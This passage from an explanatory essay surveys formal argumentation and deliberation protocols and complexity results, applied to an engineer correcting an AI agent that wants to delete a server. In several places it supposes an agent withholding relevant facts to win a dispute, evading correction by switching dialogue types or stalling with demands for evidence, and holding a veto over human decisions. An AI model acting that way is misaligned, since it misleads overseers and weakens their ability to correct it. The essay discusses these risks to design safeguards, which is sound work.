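The theorem excludes concessions and retractions because they can make people lose a dialogue they could have won. If the engineer concedes the shutdown to be polite, the agent wins even though the objection about the half-yearly report was good. The worked dialogue contains one concession and one retraction, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Without moves 6 and 10 the outcome would be the same. The agent's answer about the moved job would be undefended, the engineer's undercutting argument would be defended, and the opening claim would be out.

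The condition about making every counterargument is harder to meet. In the example with the disks, an engineer who is free to return to the main argument may still not notice that the agent's statements together imply an objection. The agent then wins even though the information in the dialogue doesn't justify its claim. Software could catch this by building every argument that follows from the participants' defended statements and applying the semantics to those arguments. Some earlier dialogue systems choose the winner in roughly this way. Prakken prefers to build the reasoning into the protocol because the result is closer to how people argue. However, the extra check seems worthwhile for an agent that can delete things.

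Ho and Schlobach extend the approach to other kinds of acceptance. In their dialogues, participants build structured arguments piece by piece by making claims, offering grounds for them, identifying facts in the knowledge base or stating something contrary to what the other has said. They prove soundness and completeness for credulous, grounded and sceptical acceptance, and what it means to win differs greatly among the three.

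In the main example, a university's records conflict about someone called Victor. The proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course, which only full professors do. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant on another course, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches that other course, so he must be a lecturer and not an assistant, and the opponent concedes. However, someone could just as successfully defend the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant, so the proponent's win shows only that Victor is possibly a researcher, which is called credulous acceptance.

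For their soundness result, Ho and Schlobach assume that dialogues are complete, meaning that nobody has left out anything that would affect the outcome. A participant who withholds an argument breaks this assumption. For example, the agent may have read a message saying that another team's backups depend on the server, but not mention it. The engineer doesn't know about the backups, so the agent wins. Software that checks the transcript can find an argument that follows from what the participants said, but not a fact that nobody stated. An agent that chooses its moves to win has a motive to withhold such facts.

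The company could reduce this risk by making the agent disclose every record it read before deciding, so that the engineer or another program can search them for objections. Engineers may also withhold information, for example because a legal hold is confidential. This is another reason to let them stop the agent without giving an argument.

### Finding where a person and an agent disagree

A person who is surprised by an agent's action may not know what to object to. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) presents a dialogue for finding where the person and the agent disagree. It is designed for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In a simplified version, the agent repeatedly takes in events, selects the highest-priority plan whose conditions match its beliefs, and carries it out. This produces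 a trace, a step-by-step record of events, beliefs, plans and actions.

The person and the agent each start with their own version of the trace. The person asks why the agent took an action at a certain time, or why it didn't. If it did act, the agent names the plan that led to the action. The person can then ask why the agent selected that plan, and the agent gives the beliefs that triggered it. If the person asks about a belief, the agent names the event or earlier plan that produced it. The person can reply that the belief didn't hold at that time, that they know of no such plan, or that a different plan should have run. In the last case the roles can reverse, and the agent asks the person to justify the alternative. When no questions remain open, comparing the two versions shows whether they differ about a belief, a plan, a plan's priority, an event or an action.

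Suppose the agent shuts down a server that was under a legal hold. Its plan applies only when it has no record of a hold, and the engineer insists that it had such a record. When asked why, the engineer says that the legal department sent the agent a notice on Monday. The agent's trace contains no such event, so the notice never arrived. This points to a fault in the delivery of notices. The engineer might never have found it by arguing about whether to shut the server down. In the case of the half-yearly report, the engineer might expect the agent to have a plan for checking scheduled jobs before a shutdown and discover that it has none.

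The gap in the log is harder to find this way. The engineer and the agent may agree that the log contained no queries and that this triggered the shutdown plan. If the agent has no belief about whether the log is complete, they will find no disagreement, even though the engineer thinks the decision was wrong. The questioning also stops when it reaches an outside event, so the engineer can't ask whether the source of that event was reliable.

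Dennis and Oren aim to explain an agent's behaviour, not correct it. When the agent takes part in the dialogue, they treat its trace as the true record of what it did, so any difference between the trace and the person's account is a mistake in the person's account. They don't model how either side should revise its beliefs afterwards, so someone still has to decide which side is right about the server and, if necessary, change the agent's beliefs or plans.

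Their rules also require participants to assert only what is in their own traces. A BDI agent can do this because its trace records what the program did, whereas a language model's account of its own reasons is not guaranteed to reflect what the model did. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* uses the traces of BDI agents to answer questions about alternatives, such as why an agent shut a server down rather than suspending it.

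### Language models in formal debates

Language models can conduct these dialogues in ordinary English, but a program has to identify the move in each sentence. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform for this called PERSUASIO, based on Prakken's 2006 review. They tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, models from 2024 and 2025. Each model debated alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve examples from a database of political arguments. The other debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates, who weren't told whether they were facing a person or a model.

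The debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. Each debater had to argue from the left or the right and could write up to five sentences per turn. A debater lost by retracting their own opening claim or conceding the opponent's. A debate was a draw if neither debater had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part.

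Robinson and colleagues ranked the nine model versions and 13 people by their debate results. For a second ranking, they showed pairs of four-turn excerpts to 3,234 people, who made 9,702 judgements about which speaker was more persuasive. The table shows some of the largest differences between the two rankings and includes GPT-4o alone for comparison.

| Debater | Rank by readers' judgements | Rank by debate results |
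|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Readers ranked all nine model versions above all 13 students. In the debate results, a student came first and five students were in the top ten. (The paper's text gives six, but its ranking lists five.) The two rankings order 38% of the pairs of debaters differently. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically, and that the opposite is true of people.

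The results support a weaker conclusion, that the models did better than the students on average in the debates, with a mean rank of 8 against about 14. Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its high rank is also less certain.

The debate results may not measure how logically the models argued. The platform doesn't calculate which moves are in and which are out. A debater who ignores every challenge but never concedes will at least draw. Each model also judged whether it had itself conceded or retracted its opening claim, so a model that rarely did either could rank highly with bad arguments. In the team versions, the prompt for choosing sentences listed concession and retraction as the least persuasive moves, which presumably made the models less likely to make them. An agent that people are supposed to correct should give up a claim when it can't defend it.

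Robinson and colleagues don't report how often the debaters broke the protocol or which rules they broke, and their classifier would make such a count unreliable. GPT-4o was the best model at identifying moves, but it scored only slightly above 0.6 out of 1 in a test on 60 sentences. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed moves against wrongly identified ones and averages over the six types. Much of the difficulty was in telling a "why" from a neutral question, and leaving out the "why" sentences raised the score to between 0.76 and 0.78. In Prakken's 2005 protocol, this confusion could decide a dispute, because an unanswered "why" makes a claim "out", while a request for information needn't count against it.

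The platform's list of replies also lacks a way to dispute an inference. After someone gives reasons for a claim, the listed replies let the other party challenge, concede or ask about one of those reasons. In the objection about the half-yearly report, the engineer accepts the reason but disputes what follows from it. The classifier would label this objection as a claim, and the record wouldn't show that it attacked the inference.

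## Deliberation dialogues: disagreement about goals, options and values

A person and an agent can disagree about a decision even when every premise is true. Suppose the log is complete, the server runs no half-yearly job and no legal hold applies. The agent proposes to shut the server down and delete its disks, which would save $50 a month. The engineer replies that nobody could rebuild the machine if someone needed it later. Each accepts what the other says, but they disagree because the agent ranks cost first and the engineer ranks recoverability first.

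Persuasion rules fit this case badly. The engineer can ask for the agent's reasons, but the reasons are true, and the agent has to concede the premises of the engineer's counterargument too. The result then depends on how the system's designer ranked the two arguments, so one side loses without having made a mistake. The dialogue is also about a single claim, so if the engineer suggests copying the disks first, the suggestion can count only as an attack on that claim. Even if the attack succeeds, nobody is committed to making the copy.

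### A protocol for choosing together

*The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) presents what it describes as the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues, in which participants choose an action together. An earlier version, *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001), gives the conditions for every move. The researchers assume that nobody starts with a fixed position and that participants share what they know. If people hold back information or preferences, they call the exchange a negotiation.

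By sharing what they know, members of a group can build a good argument that none of them could make alone. For example, the engineer may know that the server can restart from a copy of its disks, while the agent knows that storing the copy would cost $2 a month. For this reason, Hitchcock and colleagues reject the common design rule that a software agent may say only what it can already justify by itself, and they welcome even whimsical proposals.

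The protocol sorts sentences into types:

| Type | What it expresses | Server example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Something to do or recommend | Delete the disks |
| Goal | A future state that someone wants | The company spends less on idle machines |
| Constraint | A limit on the possible actions | Nobody may shut down a machine under a legal hold |
| Perspective | A criterion for judging actions | Recoverability |
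| Fact | A possible state of affairs | The server costs $50 a month |
| Evaluation | An assessment of an action by a goal, constraint or perspective | Deleting the disks is the worst option for recoverability |

A legal hold fits better in a deliberation dialogue than in the argument scheme for action, because it can be a constraint there. However, participants may revise constraints during the dialogue, so a company would have to exempt legal constraints from revision.

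The main moves are:

- *Propose* puts forward a sentence of any type without committing the speaker to it.
- *Assert* adds the sentence to the speaker's commitment store.
- *Prefer* ranks one action above another. A participant can use it only after someone has asserted an evaluation of each action, so that others can contest the grounds for the preference.
- *Ask_justify* challenges an assertion. The speaker must retract it or defend it in a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation.
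- *Move* asks everyone to say whether they accept an action as the group's decision.

Participants can also retract statements and withdraw from the dialogue. The 2007 version adds a move called *reject*, according to the outline *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008).

The server case could go through the eight stages like this:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Open | The agent asks what to do about the server, and the engineer joins |
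| Inform | The agent proposes cost as a perspective and asserts that the server costs $50 a month. The engineer proposes recoverability |
| Propose | The agent proposes deleting the disks and shutting the server down. The engineer proposes keeping it on |
| Consider | The agent asserts that keeping it on saves nothing. The engineer asserts that nobody could undo the deletion. Each prefers their own option |
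| Revise | The engineer proposes a new action: take a snapshot (a copy of the disks at one moment), then shut the server down |
| Recommend | After they evaluate the new option, the engineer moves it and the agent asserts it |
| Confirm | Both assert it again |
| Close | One of them withdraws, which ends a dialogue between two |

Participants can return to most stages as often as they like. The main limits are that they must share some information before proposing anything, make a proposal before evaluating any, and make a recommendation before confirming it.

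The revision stage draws on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp's idea that people should respond to an objection by changing the proposal. For example, if someone objects that relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, its supporters can add a requirement that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance. A revision can fail, as in Hitchcock and colleagues' example about the health risks of mobile phones. One participant proposes banning sales, and another objects to the economic cost. The first then suggests limiting use, but a third calls that impractical.

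The group adopts an action only if every participant accepts it, both when someone recommends it and again at confirmation. Silence doesn't count as acceptance. This gives the agent a veto, which is strange for a system that people are supposed to correct. If the agent refuses the snapshot, the protocol produces no decision, and what happens to the server depends on a default set outside the protocol.

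Hitchcock and colleagues contrast their model with TRAINS, a 1990s planning assistant that helped a rail-freight scheduler and treated the human user's goal as paramount. They present the equality of participants in their own model as an advantage. For correcting an agent, the TRAINS arrangement seems better, because the agent should be free to propose and object, but people shouldn't need its agreement.

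Confirmation also closes the question, so if the snapshot turns out to be unreadable, the engineer has to open a new dialogue, and the disks may be gone by then. Walton and Toniolo want models of deliberation to cover how new information changes the available actions, and suggest a knowledge base that stays open while people deliberate. Testing the snapshot before deleting anything would be a simple safeguard here.

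### When the ranking of values decides

The snapshot satisfied both sides, but sometimes no option does. Hitchcock and colleagues leave disagreements about the importance of different perspectives to future work. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives a way to represent them. It starts from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's remark that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". For example, two people can agree that higher taxes promote equality and lower taxes promote enterprise, and still vote differently.

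A value-based argumentation framework extends Dung's arguments and attacks with a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. One can then delete the failed attacks and apply Dung's semantics to the rest.

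Take four arguments about the server:

- A: Shut the server down and delete its disks, because this saves $50 a month (economy).
- B: Nobody could rebuild the server afterwards (recoverability).
- C: A snapshot taken first would keep the server recoverable (recoverability).
- D: Storing a snapshot costs money (economy).

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The table shows the preferred extension as the arguments are added. In the last column, every attack succeeds, as in Dung's framework.

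| Arguments so far | Economy first | Recoverability first | No values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | {A, B} | {B} | {B} |
| A, B, C | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A, B, C, D | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} | {B, D} |

With only A and B, the two audiences disagree about the shutdown. An audience that puts economy first accepts that nobody could rebuild the server, but doesn't think this matters enough to keep it. Adding C ends the disagreement, because C has the same value as B. Its attack on B therefore succeeds under either ranking, and both audiences accept a snapshot followed by a shutdown. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do.

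Once D is added, the audiences disagree again, but only about the snapshot. Both still accept the shutdown, but only the audience that puts recoverability first takes the snapshot. If values were ignored, D would defeat C and so reinstate B, and the $50 server would keep running because of an argument about saving $2 a month.

The graph has the same shape as one in Bench-Capon's main example. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house to save his life. This infringes her property rights, unless he compensates her. Someone then argues that a person too poor to pay should still be allowed to live. Hal may take the insulin whether life or property ranks higher, but whether he must compensate Carla depends on the ranking.

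Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, because ignoring facts would be wishful thinking. If the engineer finds that the snapshot tool can't read this server's disks, that fact defeats C for every audience. B then stands again, and without D the audiences go back to disagreeing about the shutdown. If the evidence about the tool conflicts, even a single audience can have several preferred extensions. Bench-Capon recommends settling such factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone about values.

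A serious weakness of the method is that a ranking doesn't account for amounts. If economy comes first, saving one cent justifies permanently losing a server, and if recoverability comes first, no saving is large enough to justify the loss. Few engineers would pay $10,000 a month to keep an idle machine just in case, so most don't hold either ranking. Numerical strengths can represent such trade-offs, but someone has to choose the numbers.

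Allowing each argument only one value is also restrictive, since "take a snapshot, then shut down" promotes both values. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) lets an argument promote several values. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) models disputes about whether an option promotes a value, such as whether an untested snapshot makes a server recoverable.

The framework also doesn't show whose ranking should count. Mirsky and colleagues warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. An agent's ranking presumably comes from its instructions or training, so if the company never told the agent to put cost first, the engineer can challenge the ranking itself as a mistake about what the company wants. If the company has no policy, someone with the authority to set one should choose the ranking.

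### How deliberation differs from persuasion

| | Persuasion | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose options | The proponent, whose claim opens the dialogue | Any participant, until the group confirms a choice |
| What counts as success | One side gives up its point of view | Everyone accepts the same action |
| The person's role | An opponent who can win or lose | An equal participant who can block a decision |

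Neither protocol gives the person the final say over what the agent does, so a company has to add that separately.

The same words can also have different effects in persuasion and deliberation. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) shows that a move's preconditions and its effects on commitments are very different in the two types of dialogue. In Prakken's persuasion protocol, an engineer who claims that the server should stay on must defend the claim if challenged. In a deliberation, the engineer can propose the same thing just to compare it with other options. A system that records every suggestion as a commitment would discourage people from suggesting options they aren't sure about.

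Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014) argue in *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications* that a deliberation can succeed even without a decision, and propose criteria for when to stop. For example, the agent and the engineer might learn that they can't choose sensibly until the finance team says how long the company must keep old data. That is progress, provided the agent leaves the server alone in the meantime.

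Felton and Crowell (2022) studied people's arguments and found support for the theoretical distinction between deliberation and persuasion. People with more experience of argumentation also seemed to pursue a richer range of goals. An engineer who has never used a dialogue to correct an AI agent may therefore need help to see that they can propose a third option.

### Changing the type of dialogue midway

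Mirsky and colleagues match each kind of disagreement to a type of dialogue: inquiry for an uncertain fact, deliberation for competing proposals, and possibly negotiation for conflicting interests. Walton, Atkinson and colleagues note in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue* that one type can be nested within another.

Suppose the engineer asserts that someone could restore the server from a snapshot within a day, and the agent asks for a justification. They then enter a persuasion dialogue about that claim alone. If the engineer shows a successful test, they return to comparing the options. If not, the engineer retracts the claim, and the snapshot looks less attractive on recoverability but remains an option, because retracting a claim about a proposal doesn't withdraw the proposal.

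The dialogue might become a negotiation if one team pays for the server and another wants its data. The second team would then have a reason to exaggerate how much it needs the data, so the others could no longer assume that it is sharing information freely.

An agent can also avoid correction by changing the type of dialogue. If it can't defend its claim about the log, it could say that it and the engineer have different priorities. They would then discuss trade-offs while a false premise stayed on record. Conversely, an agent could keep asking for evidence when the engineer has already accepted the facts and objects to the priorities. A useful test is whether they would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts. The system should record the result of each embedded dialogue before returning to the main one, and let the person refuse a change of type.

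### Presenting the options without recommending one

An agent could instead leave the choice to the engineer and argue for and against each option. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this approach Evaluative AI. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

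Miller worries that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Ordinary explanations don't solve this, because they give reasons for the recommended option and against the others. An Evaluative AI tool may narrow the list, but the person decides which options to examine. In his skin lesion example, the tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and shows which features count for and against each. In the server example, the agent would list deletion, taking a snapshot and leaving the machine on, and would have to mention that deletion is irreversible even if the agent favoured it.

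In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building such tools on QBAFs with weighted links. Evidence and options become arguments, and the system ranks the options by their final strength. In a simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a score or add evidence, a diagnosis or a treatment.

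They also list principles that a ranking should satisfy. For instance, new evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and options with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing semantics meet both conditions, but it is unclear whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when scores change slightly. In the medical example, the treatments are tied, so a small change to one score could put either on top.

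A ranking with a clear winner looks a lot like a recommendation, even though Yin and colleagues say it isn't a final decision. Miller himself warned that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option, and suggested showing a set of likely options instead. For the server, the agent could show the arguments without the overall scores, at least until the engineer has formed a view.

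Miller also acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. An engineer couldn't compare options for every command an agent runs, but could do so before the agent deletes a disk. Evaluative AI also doesn't help determine what stakeholders value. It can show the engineer that deleting the disk saves money and makes its data unrecoverable, but not which matters more.

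### Tests with people

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence about the model's prediction, not the prediction itself. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

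| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% |
| Evidence about a hidden prediction | 54% | 41% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices also gave better-calibrated answers, and took no longer. But if the percentages stayed the same for a model that was right more than about three-quarters of the time, hiding its prediction would lose more correct answers than it gained. Balanced evidence can also mislead people. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and in a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that wrong price.

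Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI help, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without help. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

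A lower threshold for saying yes isn't always worse, since people without help were very reluctant to say it and presumably missed many themes that were there. A lower threshold would matter more if saying yes meant deleting a server, because wrongly deleting it could destroy data, while wrongly keeping it would cost $50 a month.

These tasks had right answers, so the results don't show whether withholding a recommendation helps people who agree on the facts but rank values differently. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and Zheng (2024) tested a system closer to a dialogue, in which a language model connects a person to a specialised prediction model. The person and the AI compare opinions on each dimension of a decision, discuss their differences and update their views. In an exploratory study on graduate admissions, people relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better with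 this system than with conventional explanations. Unlike Prudence, the system gave its own opinions, so an agent may be able to help people think while sharing its view, as long as they can dispute each part of it.

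## The cost of judging arguments and of arguing well

Benk and Miller found that exploring the evidence slows people down. Correcting an agent through argument takes reading time, and someone also has to write the arguments, choose what to say next, and compute which arguments stand. Computer scientists have studied the computation most closely, but in a dispute about one server it probably takes the least effort of these four tasks.

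### Computing which arguments stand

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. A problem is in the class P, and counts as tractable, if some program always finishes within a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² steps for n arguments. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, survey where questions about acceptance fall. Three harder classes matter here:

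- *NP* contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly, such as a set of arguments that includes the shutdown and defends itself.
- *coNP* contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof.
- *The second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains questions such as "For every set that one side could name, could the other side name a set in reply?"

In the table, "complete" means that the question is among the hardest in its class.

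| Semantics | Is A in at least one extension? (credulous) | Is A in every extension? (sceptical) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Grounded semantics is easy to compute because each round either labels another argument or ends the process, so n arguments need at most about n rounds. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is the hardest case. Suppose the engineer names an admissible set that leaves out A, the argument for the shutdown. The agent can reply with a larger admissible set that contains the engineer's, which shows that the engineer's set wasn't a preferred extension. A is in every preferred extension only if the agent has such a reply to every set the engineer could name.

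The classes also affect what each side can show the other. An agent that acts on credulous acceptance can print one set containing A, and the engineer can check it. If the agent needs A to be in every stable extension, the engineer can show that this condition fails by producing one that omits A. The agent has no known way to prove as briefly that no such extension exists.

To prove that credulous acceptance is hard, Dvořák and Dunne translate a famous hard problem into it. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, an agent might have to decide which servers to leave on, under conditions such as "server 1 or server 2 stays on" and "server 1 or server 3 goes off". The translation works like this:

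1. For each server, add the arguments "it stays on" and "it goes off", which attack each other.
2. For each condition, add the argument "this condition fails". Every choice that would meet the condition attacks it.
3. Add the argument "the plan works". Every "this condition fails" argument attacks it.

A set of arguments that defends "the plan works" has to attack every "this condition fails" argument, so for each condition, it must include a choice that meets it. It can't include both choices for the same server, because they attack each other. So "the plan works" is in some preferred extension exactly when a workable plan exists.

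The translation is quick, so a fast method for credulous acceptance would also solve every problem of this kind. Fifty servers allow about 10¹⁵ plans. Nobody has found a method that is fast in all cases, and most researchers believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Pairs of arguments that attack each other make the problem difficult, because each pair forces a choice. If attacks never run in a circle, the three semantics give the same result, and labelling gives the answer quickly.

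### What solvers manage in practice

Most real frameworks are easier than the worst case, and a competition held every two years measures how much easier. *ICCMA 2023* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen) reports on 329 frameworks with between 100 and 2.5 million arguments. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) gives the 2025 results for 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments. In both competitions, each program had 20 minutes per question.

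| Question | Frameworks solved by at least one program, 2023 | Best program's average score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, credulous | 314 of 329 | 88 seconds |
| Preferred, sceptical | 303 of 329 | 127 seconds |
| Stable, credulous | 315 of 329 | 73 seconds |
| Stable, sceptical | 307 of 329 | 103 seconds |

The 2025 scores count each failure as 2,400 seconds, so the best program on the hardest of these questions failed on at most 17 of the 322 frameworks. All the programs that produced the 2023 figures translate the question into a satisfiability problem, the reverse of the translation above, and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

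A framework's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. In 2023, at least one program could answer each of the four questions for every framework in a family that went up to 89,425 arguments. Under two other semantics, semi-stable and stage, every program failed on some frameworks. The smallest of these had 301 arguments, and a dispute about one server will rarely reach 100.

An approximation that takes less computation also did well. The program HARPER++ answers the sceptical question for preferred semantics by computing only the grounded extension. In 2023 it was right on 300 of the 303 questions that the exact programs had settled. Always answering "no" would have been right on 271 of them, but HARPER++ must also have been right on at least 29 of the other 32, where the correct answer was "yes". The grounded extension lies inside every preferred extension, so this shortcut can wrongly delay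 a shutdown but can't wrongly approve one.

An objection changes the framework, and the competition has a separate track for frameworks that change. In 2023, each test in this track had 64 rounds, with 16 questions and 32 added or deleted arguments per round, and a program had 20 minutes to finish each test. The winner, Crustabri, which reuses earlier work after each change, completed at least 78% of the tests on credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. Another team entered two versions of its program, and the one that started from scratch after each change scored better than the one that reused earlier work. A system for correcting agents can therefore probably recompute everything after each objection.

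These programs can make mistakes. In the 2025 track for changing frameworks, the two entrants gave different answers to one sceptical question, so at least one of them was wrong. The main track guards against such mistakes by requiring programs to give evidence for their answers, such as an extension that contains A when they report that one exists. An agent that can delete servers should have to provide the same kind of evidence.

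Building arguments from rules adds computation. In the 2023 track for assumption-based argumentation, ASPforABA, which works directly with sets of assumptions, answered 376 of 400 sceptical questions under preferred semantics. AcbAr, which first converts the rules into a graph of arguments and attacks, answered 217.

### Numerical strengths with and without cycles

If a QBAF has no cycles, a program can compute all its strengths in one pass. Yin and colleagues note that this takes linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. If it has cycles, the program starts from the base scores and repeatedly updates all the strengths until they settle, which may never happen.

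Suppose "the job moved" and "the job didn't move" attack each other, and both have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, each has an attacker at full strength, so both fall to 0. Each then has an attacker with no strength, so both return to 1, and the strengths alternate forever. A program would accept both statements if it stopped after 1,000 rounds, but reject both if it stopped after 1,001. With base scores of 0.9, both strengths would settle at about 0.47.

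One remedy is to change the strengths continuously, moving each one a small part of the way towards its new value at every step. In the example with base scores of 1, both strengths then settle at 0.5. According to Yin and colleagues, this has fixed every known failure, though that doesn't prove it always will.

### Choosing what to say

Working out what follows from a set of statements can be much easier than deciding which statements to make. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, study two players who share the same facts but each know some rules that the other doesn't. On each turn, a player reveals some of their private rules so that their own conclusion follows from the shared facts and all the rules revealed so far. Checking what follows takes linear time, but deciding whether any selection of private rules would work is NP-complete.

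The choice is hard because saying more can help or hurt. In one of their examples, moved here to the server case, the engineer could argue that the server should stay on because the half-yearly report runs there. The engineer could add that somebody is using the server, since it holds old invoices and a nightly job therefore copies its disks. The agent has no reply if the engineer mentions only the report, but mentioning the nightly job as well lets the agent answer that the data are safe elsewhere and a spare machine could do the work.

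In another of their examples, the full argument wins where the short one loses, because the extra rule blocks the other side's reply. A player with 30 private rules has about a billion possible selections to consider. The problem covers only the current turn, and a selection that works now may fail after the next reply.

If both players know all the rules, each can compute the outcome and the game takes a single move. An engineer and an agent that want the right decision can therefore avoid the problem by telling each other everything relevant, but it arises when one of them is trying to win. NP-complete problems are often solvable in practice, and the agent can search much faster than the engineer. NP-completeness therefore wouldn't offer much protection against an agent that withholds information, so the company should require disclosure instead.

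Finding even one argument can be hard in some logics. Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud studied the complexity of dialogues between agents in 2003. In these dialogues, an agent supports a claim with a set of beliefs that don't contradict each other, and the claim must be true in every situation in which all of those beliefs are true. Deciding whether such a set exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is much easier to compute what follows from the rules in Governatori and colleagues' system, because those rules run in only one direction.

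A speaker may also want to know whether an argument would persuade people with different priorities. In a value-based framework, it is NP-complete to decide whether at least one ranking of the values makes an argument acceptable, and coNP-complete to decide whether every ranking does. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, look for cases that are easier:

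- Both questions take polynomial time if no value has more than two arguments and the arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either group.
- Both take linear time if the graph remains close to a tree after one links all the arguments that share a value.

Small changes can remove these guarantees. Both questions are hard again if there are two arguments per value but no such split into groups. With three arguments per value, they are hard even if the attacks form a tree.

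The four arguments about deleting the server's disks and taking a snapshot meet the first condition because two are about economy, two are about recoverability, and the attacks form a single chain. A third argument about economy would violate the condition, but this wouldn't matter in practice, because two values have only two possible rankings and a program can try both. Ten values have 3.6 million rankings, and fifteen have 1.3 trillion. Kim and colleagues call checking 3.6 million rankings impractical, although a modern computer could probably check them all for a small graph.

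### Writing and reading the arguments

If a language model writes the arguments, their number can grow quickly. If every argument above the bottom layer has b attackers and b supporters, a tree with two layers below the claim has 1 + 2b + (2b)² arguments, including the claim. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that builds such trees with one or two layers and lets the user choose b from 1 to 4. Its example, about whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, uses two layers and b = 1, which gives seven arguments.

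The table assumes one model call to write each argument below the claim and one to score each argument, including the claim. It also assumes that a person reads each argument in ten seconds, which is enough time for about 40 words at an ordinary reading speed.

| b | Arguments | Model calls | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 21 | 41 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 43 | 85 | 7 minutes |
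| 4 | 73 | 145 | 12 minutes |

The system can make many of these calls at the same time or combine several into one, but a person has to read the 73 arguments one at a time. With b = 4, a third layer would bring the total to 585 arguments, which would take more than an hour and a half to read. Dejl and colleagues stop at two layers to avoid overloading users.

Checking the arguments takes even longer. If the engineer needs five minutes to compare each argument below the claim with the company's records, checking the largest tree in the table would take six hours.

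A program could choose which arguments the engineer reads by removing each one in turn, recomputing the claim's strength, and showing the engineer those whose removal would change the decision. This should take well under a second for 73 arguments.

However, testing arguments one at a time can miss weaknesses that several of them share. In the case of the four weak signs of disuse, a program that removed only one argument at a time would show the engineer none of them, although refuting all four would stop the shutdown. The list would also depend on the scores, and it couldn't include an argument that the model never wrote.

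### Following one disputed path

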